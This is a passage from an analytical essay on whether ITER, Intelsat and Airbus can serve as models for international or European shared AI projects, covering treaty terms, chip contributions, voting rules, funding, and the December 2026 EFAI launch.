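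Some Europeans object to Russia's role in ITER. Members of the European Parliament have asked whether the EU plans to end its dependence on Russian participation, and European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026) criticises the sanctions exception for Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Politics also disrupted ITER in 2014, when its Council moved a meeting out of Russia because American sanctions made it hard for US delegates to attend, according to Physics World's *US sanctions on Russia hit ITER council*.

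ITER is therefore good evidence that a treaty can keep hostile countries working together but weaker evidence that they would choose to start such a project now. Fusion has also been fairly safe to share because it has not yet produced a power station. Andersen expects Russia's place to become a much bigger question if the research succeeds. Governments, by contrast, already treat AI as important to their security. Even ITER's treaty lets members withhold technology when their export controls require it, so the United States could sign a similar treaty for AI and still refuse to send China its best chips.

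Under an AI treaty without an expulsion clause, a member that turned hostile would keep its access to the shared models. But an expulsion clause would make members want to keep their own laboratories in case the others expelled them, and the project would have to compete with those laboratories for chips and researchers.

### When private firms move faster

ITER's slowness matters more now that private companies are trying to build fusion power plants. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission set out a plan to have rules and finance ready by 2034 for companies to build Europe's first commercial plants, without favouring any one design. ITER's deuterium-tritium experiments are due five years after that date. Feore notes that the technical and financial obstacles are still formidable, so the companies may be late too. Barabaschi maintains that only ITER can meet its main scientific goals.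 ITER's suppliers have also learned to make parts that private reactors may need. If those suppliers help private firms achieve fusion power first, the members will still have gained something from ITER.

A public AI project would start behind the private models, so it could not take as long to prepare as ITER did. ITER's founders took 21 years to get from the summit to the treaty, and the transformer is only nine years old.

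### In-kind payment with chips

Members of an AI project could pay in chips, electricity, data or staff. The following example and its numbers are invented. Seven members agree to build a €110 billion computing centre with shares like ITER's, so the host owes €50 billion and each of the others owes €10 billion. Two of the others owe their share in chips, and the treaty defines how much computing power counts as €10 billion. Each year, a euro buys 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before.

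The first member delivers its chips on time and spends €10 billion, while the second delivers three years late. If a euro buys 50% more computing each year, it buys about 3.4 times as much by then, so the second member can meet the same obligation for about €3 billion. If the centre needs both deliveries before it can start, and chips are worth running for only five years, the first member's chips have two useful years left, whereas a magnet stored for three years is still worth installing.

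The treaty could set contributions in euros instead of computing power. A late member would then have to spend the full €10 billion, but it would deliver 3.4 times as much computing power as a punctual member, so members would still have a reason to wait. A fine for late delivery would help, but it would be simpler for members to pay cash into a central fund that buys chips when the centre is ready for them. The centre would need seven generations of chips over a 35-year treaty, and under ITER's rules members could reopen the argument about who supplies what for each generation.

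In-kind payment makes more sense for buildings and power stations, which last for decades. Data would be awkward to contribute because members would struggle to agree on its price, and nobody can remove it from a trained model. Staff may be the most valuable contribution. ITER's members learn by making difficult parts, but most members of an AI project would buy their chips from the same few foreign suppliers and learn little. They would learn more by sending engineers to help train the models, provided the project let the engineers see how the models worked.

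### Intelsat, a treaty with customers

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, collected money from its members instead of parts. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites, and in return received a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up by law, managed the system and bought satellites through competition. Members' firms received contracts in proportion to investment only if their price and quality were competitive. This was a weaker guarantee of work than ITER's division of parts or the work-sharing among the Airbus partners.

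Votes depended on expected use of the network, which the founders estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision also required 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so the Americans needed some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Europe could therefore delay these decisions for 60 days but could not block them if the other three backed the United States. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

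Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, offers Intelsat as a complement to the usual models, not as a clearly better one. Like Chessen and Martell, it expects AGI to be a general-purpose technology. It thinks AGI's main uses would be commercial, whereas CERN's were scientific and the Manhattan Project's were military. Forethought argues that any realistic plan must appeal to the United States, as Intelsat did. The US government could have built a network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. AT&T's planned system would have served mainly rich countries and needed more expensive ground stations. The US government used Intelsat to push for satellites in fixed positions over the Earth, which suited poorer countries better. Forethought concludes that an international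 AI project could likewise steer development towards safer and more useful systems.

Intelsat was also quick. Its founders signed two years after the American law that created COMSAT, launched a satellite the next year and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. They managed this by signing interim agreements and postponing the hardest questions. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and took management away from COMSAT.

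Intelsat had an easier task than ITER, though. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before Intelsat's founders signed, while ITER's members were attempting something that nobody had done. The Soviet Union was not a founder of Intelsat, and American officials had avoided negotiating through the United Nations partly because they feared the Soviets would cause delays. Intelsat is evidence that a leading country can organise its allies quickly, but ITER is the better precedent for whether rivals can build AI together.

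Forethought's proposal would probably begin with a few allies, possibly only the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), though Forethought concedes that including China could reduce the danger of a race or a war. Military uses are another obstacle. AGI would matter far more to armed forces than communications satellites did, and American export rules made it hard even for Intelsat to obtain military technology. Allies also have more to bargain with today, because the United States depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them. That could make an agreement fairer but slower to negotiate. The United States accepted a smaller vote in Intelsat in 1973, after using its early control to choose the technology. Forethought admits that the United States might refuse a similar bargain over AGI if it expected its lead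 to grow.

Forethought argues that Intelsat is a promising design for an international AGI project, but not that such a project is desirable. It leaves open how members would enforce the agreement, which could be decisive if one of them gained a large lead. Ownership is just as difficult. In 1962 the US government controlled every American rocket that could launch a satellite, so AT&T needed its cooperation. Private companies now own the leading models and nearly all advanced AI chips, so a government that wanted an Intelsat for AGI would have to persuade them to join, buy them out or force them.

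## Airbus and the case for a shared commercial company

Airbus had to sell aircraft to airlines that were already buying from Boeing, whereas Intelsat sold a service that almost nobody else could offer. Airbus began as a partnership of European manufacturers with government backing, and it now delivers more airliners than any other company. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries outside the United States and China build a shared AI company in the same way.

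The phrase is older than their paper. They cite a 2024 El País article that called for an "AIbus". Szczepanski (2025) reports in *The Concorde Foundation proposes an AI Airbus* that the Fondation Concorde, a French think tank, proposed an AI Airbus in February 2025.

### From the A300 to a single company

In the 1960s several European firms built airliners, but each sold too few to recover its development costs. In September 1967 the French, German and British governments agreed to jointly develop a wide-body jet, the A300. Britain withdrew in 1969 because it doubted that the aircraft would sell, but the British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a private contractor and made the wings. France and Germany signed a new agreement that May, and their manufacturers founded Airbus Industrie in 1970. Spain joined in 1971 and Britain returned in 1979.

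Airbus Industrie was a consortium that sold aircraft built by its owners. After 1979 the French and German partners each held 37.9 percent, British Aerospace 20 percent and Spain's CASA 4.2 percent. Tan and colleagues write that France specialised in avionics and final assembly, Germany in fuselages, Britain in wings and Spain in tails. Each country therefore got skilled work in return for its money. European officials call this fair return, the expectation that each member gets back contracts, jobs or technology in proportion to what it pays.

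Governments funded the development of new aircraft with loans, called launch aid, which the manufacturers repaid from sales. If an aircraft sold badly, the governments might never recover all their money. Launch aid moved part of the risk from the manufacturers to taxpayers, at a time when one failed airliner could ruin a company.

The A300 entered service in 1974, five years after the Franco-German agreement, but almost no airlines bought it at first. From late 1975 Airbus went nearly a year and a half without an order, and finished aircraft sat unsold in Toulouse. The breakthrough came in 1978, when Eastern Air Lines, an American carrier, ordered 23 A300s after borrowing four for six months. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 34 years after the agreement, and a private investor would probably have given up long before then.

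The consortium became harder to run as it grew. The partners negotiated over what each part should cost, and each had a reason to hide its real costs from the others. In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged into one group, EADS, and in 2001 Airbus became a single company with its own factories and accounts. British Aerospace's successor kept a fifth of it until 2006.

National divisions outlasted the merger. Engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse designed the A380, a giant double-deck airliner, with different versions of the same software, and the wiring did not fit. Airbus delivered the first A380 in 2007, about two years late. It built only 251 before ending production in 2021, because most airlines preferred smaller aircraft. Tan and colleagues concede that the A380 failed, citing a chapter by the economist Paul Seabright on the hidden costs of political sponsorship.

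### Who gained and who objected

In 1995, Seabright and Damien Neven simulated the airliner market with and without Airbus. They estimated that Europe would probably gain overall, largely because Airbus was taking profits that American manufacturers would otherwise have made.

That is a good result for European taxpayers but an obvious grievance for Americans. In 1992 the two sides agreed to limit launch aid to a third of an aircraft's development cost, with repayment within 17 years. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2004 and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where the EU filed its own complaint about American support for Boeing. The WTO found unlawful subsidies on both sides. By 2020 it had authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year and European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods. The two sides suspended the tariffs in 2021.

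Airbus therefore strengthened cooperation inside Europe but created a long dispute with an ally, the United States. A subsidised AI company could expect a similar reaction from Washington and would be more vulnerable to it. Boeing could not stop Airbus from building aircraft, but nearly every AI developer outside China depends on American chips.

### The Public AI Company

Tan, Jackson and their co-authors, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle, write for middle powers, countries with AI talent and money but no firm as large as the leading American and Chinese ones. They think these countries fail because they act separately. A government that spends $30 million on a public model or $500 million on a data centre can't compete with the leading developers, and its neighbours are spending similar sums on the same work. National laboratories have powerful supercomputers but little experience of turning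 research into products, so they publish models that few people use.

Supporting a private national champion has not solved this either. In mid-2025 ChatGPT had about 80 percent of the world's consumer chatbot market, while Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, had less than 4 percent in France itself. A successful firm may also be sold abroad, as when the American chipmaker AMD bought Silo, a Finnish AI company that had used publicly funded supercomputers.

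Under their plan, each country would choose a company, a public laboratory or a partnership of the two to join a Public AI Company. The members would share pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a huge body of text. They would also share computing power, a brand and a single interface for customers, "one API, not twenty". Each member would then adapt the common model to its own language and culture and run it in local data centres. The authors compare the members to national airlines, which buy the same aircraft and fly them under their own names.

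They want to start with two to four laboratories instead of twenty. They estimate that a team of ten could build a first product in three months, using existing open models and about $150,000 of computing time. They would train a $2 billion model later, if at all, because open models are already good enough for many purposes. They also want the company to have milestones and a plan to shut down if it misses them.

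The small start is the most convincing part of the plan because it would test whether the partners can work together before any government has spent much. The difficult arguments would begin later, over who trains a $2 billion model and where, so the small start would not test whether the partners can resolve them.

They are less convincing about the market. In August 2025 they wrote that speculative money for training frontier models was tapering off, that most private companies were giving up pre-training, and that this left an opening for a public competitor. Smaller firms may have given up, but the largest now spend far more than they did then. The prediction that a consortium would "immediately become a global contender" now looks much too optimistic.

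### An airliner and a language model

Tan and colleagues list several differences between the aircraft and AI industries. Nobody in 1965 could copy a Boeing 707, but an AI developer can download an open model and build on it. This makes it cheaper to enter the market but harder to earn money, since competitors can use the same model. Airliners stay in production for decades, while AI companies release new models every few months. In the 1960s a few national airlines and armed forces bought most large aircraft, so governments could help guarantee demand, whereas AI has hundreds of millions of users and many business customers.

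The speed of AI development would change how launch aid works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments lend €2 billion for a new product. Repaying the loan over 17 years takes about €118 million a year before interest. Tan and colleagues suggest that a publicly regulated AI company might need to recover the cost of a model in two or three years. Repaying the loan over three years would take about €667 million a year, and the company would need another loan for the next model before it had repaid the first. Governments could instead lend for data centres and power supplies, which last longer than models, but the company would then have to fund the riskiest cost, developing the models, itself.

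Neven and Seabright estimate that Europe gained from Airbus mainly by winning profits from American firms. Tan and colleagues want the Public AI Company to put public value ahead of profit, and they favour running the national members like public utilities, with limited returns and affordable access for everyone. That may be a better use of AI, but its benefits would have to come from cheaper services and greater independence, and the financial success of Airbus is not evidence that the company would deliver either.

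### Nouveau's four conditions

*Airbus of… Lessons for European Industrial Collaboration*, a September 2026 paper by Patricia Nouveau for the Brussels think tank CERRE, is more cautious. Nouveau sees lessons in Airbus but no blueprint to copy. She compares it with other European projects, including Unidata in computing, Gaia-X in cloud services and Galileo in satellite navigation. She finds that cooperation works better when the partners have no attractive alternative and bring different skills, when governments can create demand, and when everyone expects a fair return.

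A shared company can collapse when a member has an alternative, as Unidata did. Siemens, Philips and the French computer maker CII formed Unidata in 1973 to compete with IBM. Two years later the French government chose to merge CII with the French subsidiary of Honeywell, an American company, and Unidata collapsed. Any member of an AI consortium would be similarly tempted to buy American models that are better than the consortium's, download open ones or support its own national firm. Germany, for example, set up a separate €125 million programme for new European AI laboratories in May 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026).

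But relying on American suppliers is becoming less comfortable. In June 2026, a European Commission report warned that dependence on foreign cloud and AI companies could interrupt services and expose data to other governments, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). If Washington restricted access to its best models, middle powers would have a much stronger reason to stay together. The case for an AI Airbus depends heavily on how reliable they expect American suppliers to be.

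AI companies also complement one another poorly. Airbus could give the wings to Britain and the tail to Spain because separate factories can make the parts of an aircraft. Mistral, Canada's Cohere and the national laboratories all train language models, and they compete for the same engineers and customers. Several teams can prepare data or test the model, but one team has to run the main training. The other members would have to let a competitor do the work from which a company learns the most. Partners from different parts of the supply chain, such as a chip equipment maker and a model developer, would cooperate more easily.

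Governments have more power over demand in some markets than in others. Galileo ran years late and over budget, but it survived because the EU could pay for the satellites itself and did not need to sell the signal. Gaia-X, which France and Germany promoted from 2019 as an alternative to depending on American cloud companies, had to persuade businesses that were free to stay with Amazon or Microsoft. It also admitted those companies as members. Tan and colleagues cite it as a warning about political projects that make little commercial sense.

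Governments could buy AI models for hospitals, schools, tax offices and armed forces. Tan and colleagues recommend such purchases but concede that, because demand is scattered, governments will have to rely mainly on funding computing power, talent and models. A company with only public customers might survive, as Galileo did, but it would not be a commercial company like Airbus.

*Airbus for AI* departs furthest from Airbus on fair return. It proposes no permanent national quotas, so that managers can give work to whoever does it best. The A380's wiring problems and ITER's delays both support this proposal. But quotas helped persuade governments to pay for Airbus, and without them the Spanish parliament could reasonably ask why it should pay for a training centre in another country. Under the proposal, Spain could be offered a Spanish version of the model, local data centres and a role that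 changes as its skills develop. However, it would still learn less than the country that trained the original model, and it could get a Spanish version without joining by adapting a free open model.

### FCAS as a test

France and Germany announced the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined later. Its centrepiece was a new fighter for their air forces. The governments were paying for development and would be the first customers, so the project had more powerful buyers than an AI company is likely to have. Dassault, the French maker of the Rafale fighter, was to lead the work on the aircraft, with Airbus representing Germany and Spain. The two companies argued for years over control of the design and shares of the work, and the fighter project collapsed in 2026.

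Nouveau's other conditions explain the failure well. Dassault had already built a fighter without foreign partners and could expect to do so again. Germany had ordered American F-35s and had built the Eurofighter with other countries. Dassault and Airbus had overlapping skills in the most valuable design work, and both wanted to do it, so each saw a larger share for the other as an unfair return.

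FCAS is only one case, and a fighter involves military secrets and export rules that a civilian language model might avoid. Still, it shows that guaranteed demand isn't always enough to keep partners together when they want the same job. Mistral and a German competitor would be in a similar position to Dassault and Airbus if their governments told them to build one model. Starting with a few laboratories, as advised, would reduce the number of rivals, but the dispute that wrecked the fighter was between only two companies.

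### What Europe launched in Paris

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a plan to combine public computing capacity with private investment, with the European Commission's support. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and expects the laboratory to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). If that is part of the €1 billion, most of the money is private.

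EFAI is a non-profit laboratory for open research, so it resembles CERN much more than Airbus. It will study new designs for AI, including models of the physical world, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written news digest. Unlike Airbus, it has no product to sell or to build across national factories. But it depends on private money, which CERN does not, and investors may eventually want something in return that open publication cannot give them.

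An earlier plan suggests what that might be. In November 2025 France, Germany and the Commission announced a non-profit European Frontier AI Initiative, which was due to launch in late March 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* reported that its early priorities included models of the physical world, so EFAI looks like the same project under a new name. If so, it launched eight months late. *Frontier AI initiative*, by CFG, a think tank that supported the plan, explains that the laboratory would develop new companies and hand them over once private capital could take them on. It would then be a shared laboratory like CERN that tries to create a few companies like Airbus.

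At the same summit, eight large companies announced industrial projects that look more like Airbus. The companies are Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that Mistral will develop computing capacity with ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-production machines. BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will set up chip design centres. Mistral will also work with BMW and Siemens on models for designing and testing vehicles, and with Airbus on low-emission aircraft.

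These partners meet Nouveau's condition of complementary skills far better than a group of language-model developers would. BMW makes cars and Mistral makes AI models, so neither threatens the other's business. BMW and Airbus can also use what they help to build, so governments have less need to find customers. But the companies have announced separate partnerships, without the common product or joint owner that defined Airbus. The Commission is preparing a fund that could buy shares in European technology companies. Shares would give taxpayers part of the profit if a company succeeded, while launch aid usually gives them repayments linked to sales.

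The French presidency estimates that the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. That is a government's best case for projects it has just helped to launch, and it measures future output, so it can't be compared with an AI developer's budget. The sums that people have committed or sought are easier to compare. The table converts euros at the July 2026 rate in McNeil's article, about $1.14:

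| Project or company | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI | over $1.1 billion | initial funding |
| About 30 projects by 80 other companies | over $3.4 billion | total value presented in Paris |
| Seven EU AI gigafactories | $34.2 billion | $11.4 billion of public money and $22.8 billion sought from investors |
| Anthropic | $70.7 billion | infrastructure commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026 |

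Commitments by one American company, Anthropic, for a single year are about 60 times EFAI's entire initial funding. Much of Anthropic's capacity will serve customers, so the difference in research budgets is smaller, but EFAI's private money comes to only €160 million a year. Le Fil IA gives EFAI's computing allowance as 100 million chip-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Each planned gigafactory, a very large data centre for AI, would have at least 100,000 chips.

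EFAI could do useful work with that allowance if it tests ideas that the large companies neglect. It would need far more to compete with their best products. CFG cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models. The gigafactories are closer to the necessary scale, and a shared company could rent space in them. European governments would first have to agree on which of their companies would train the model.
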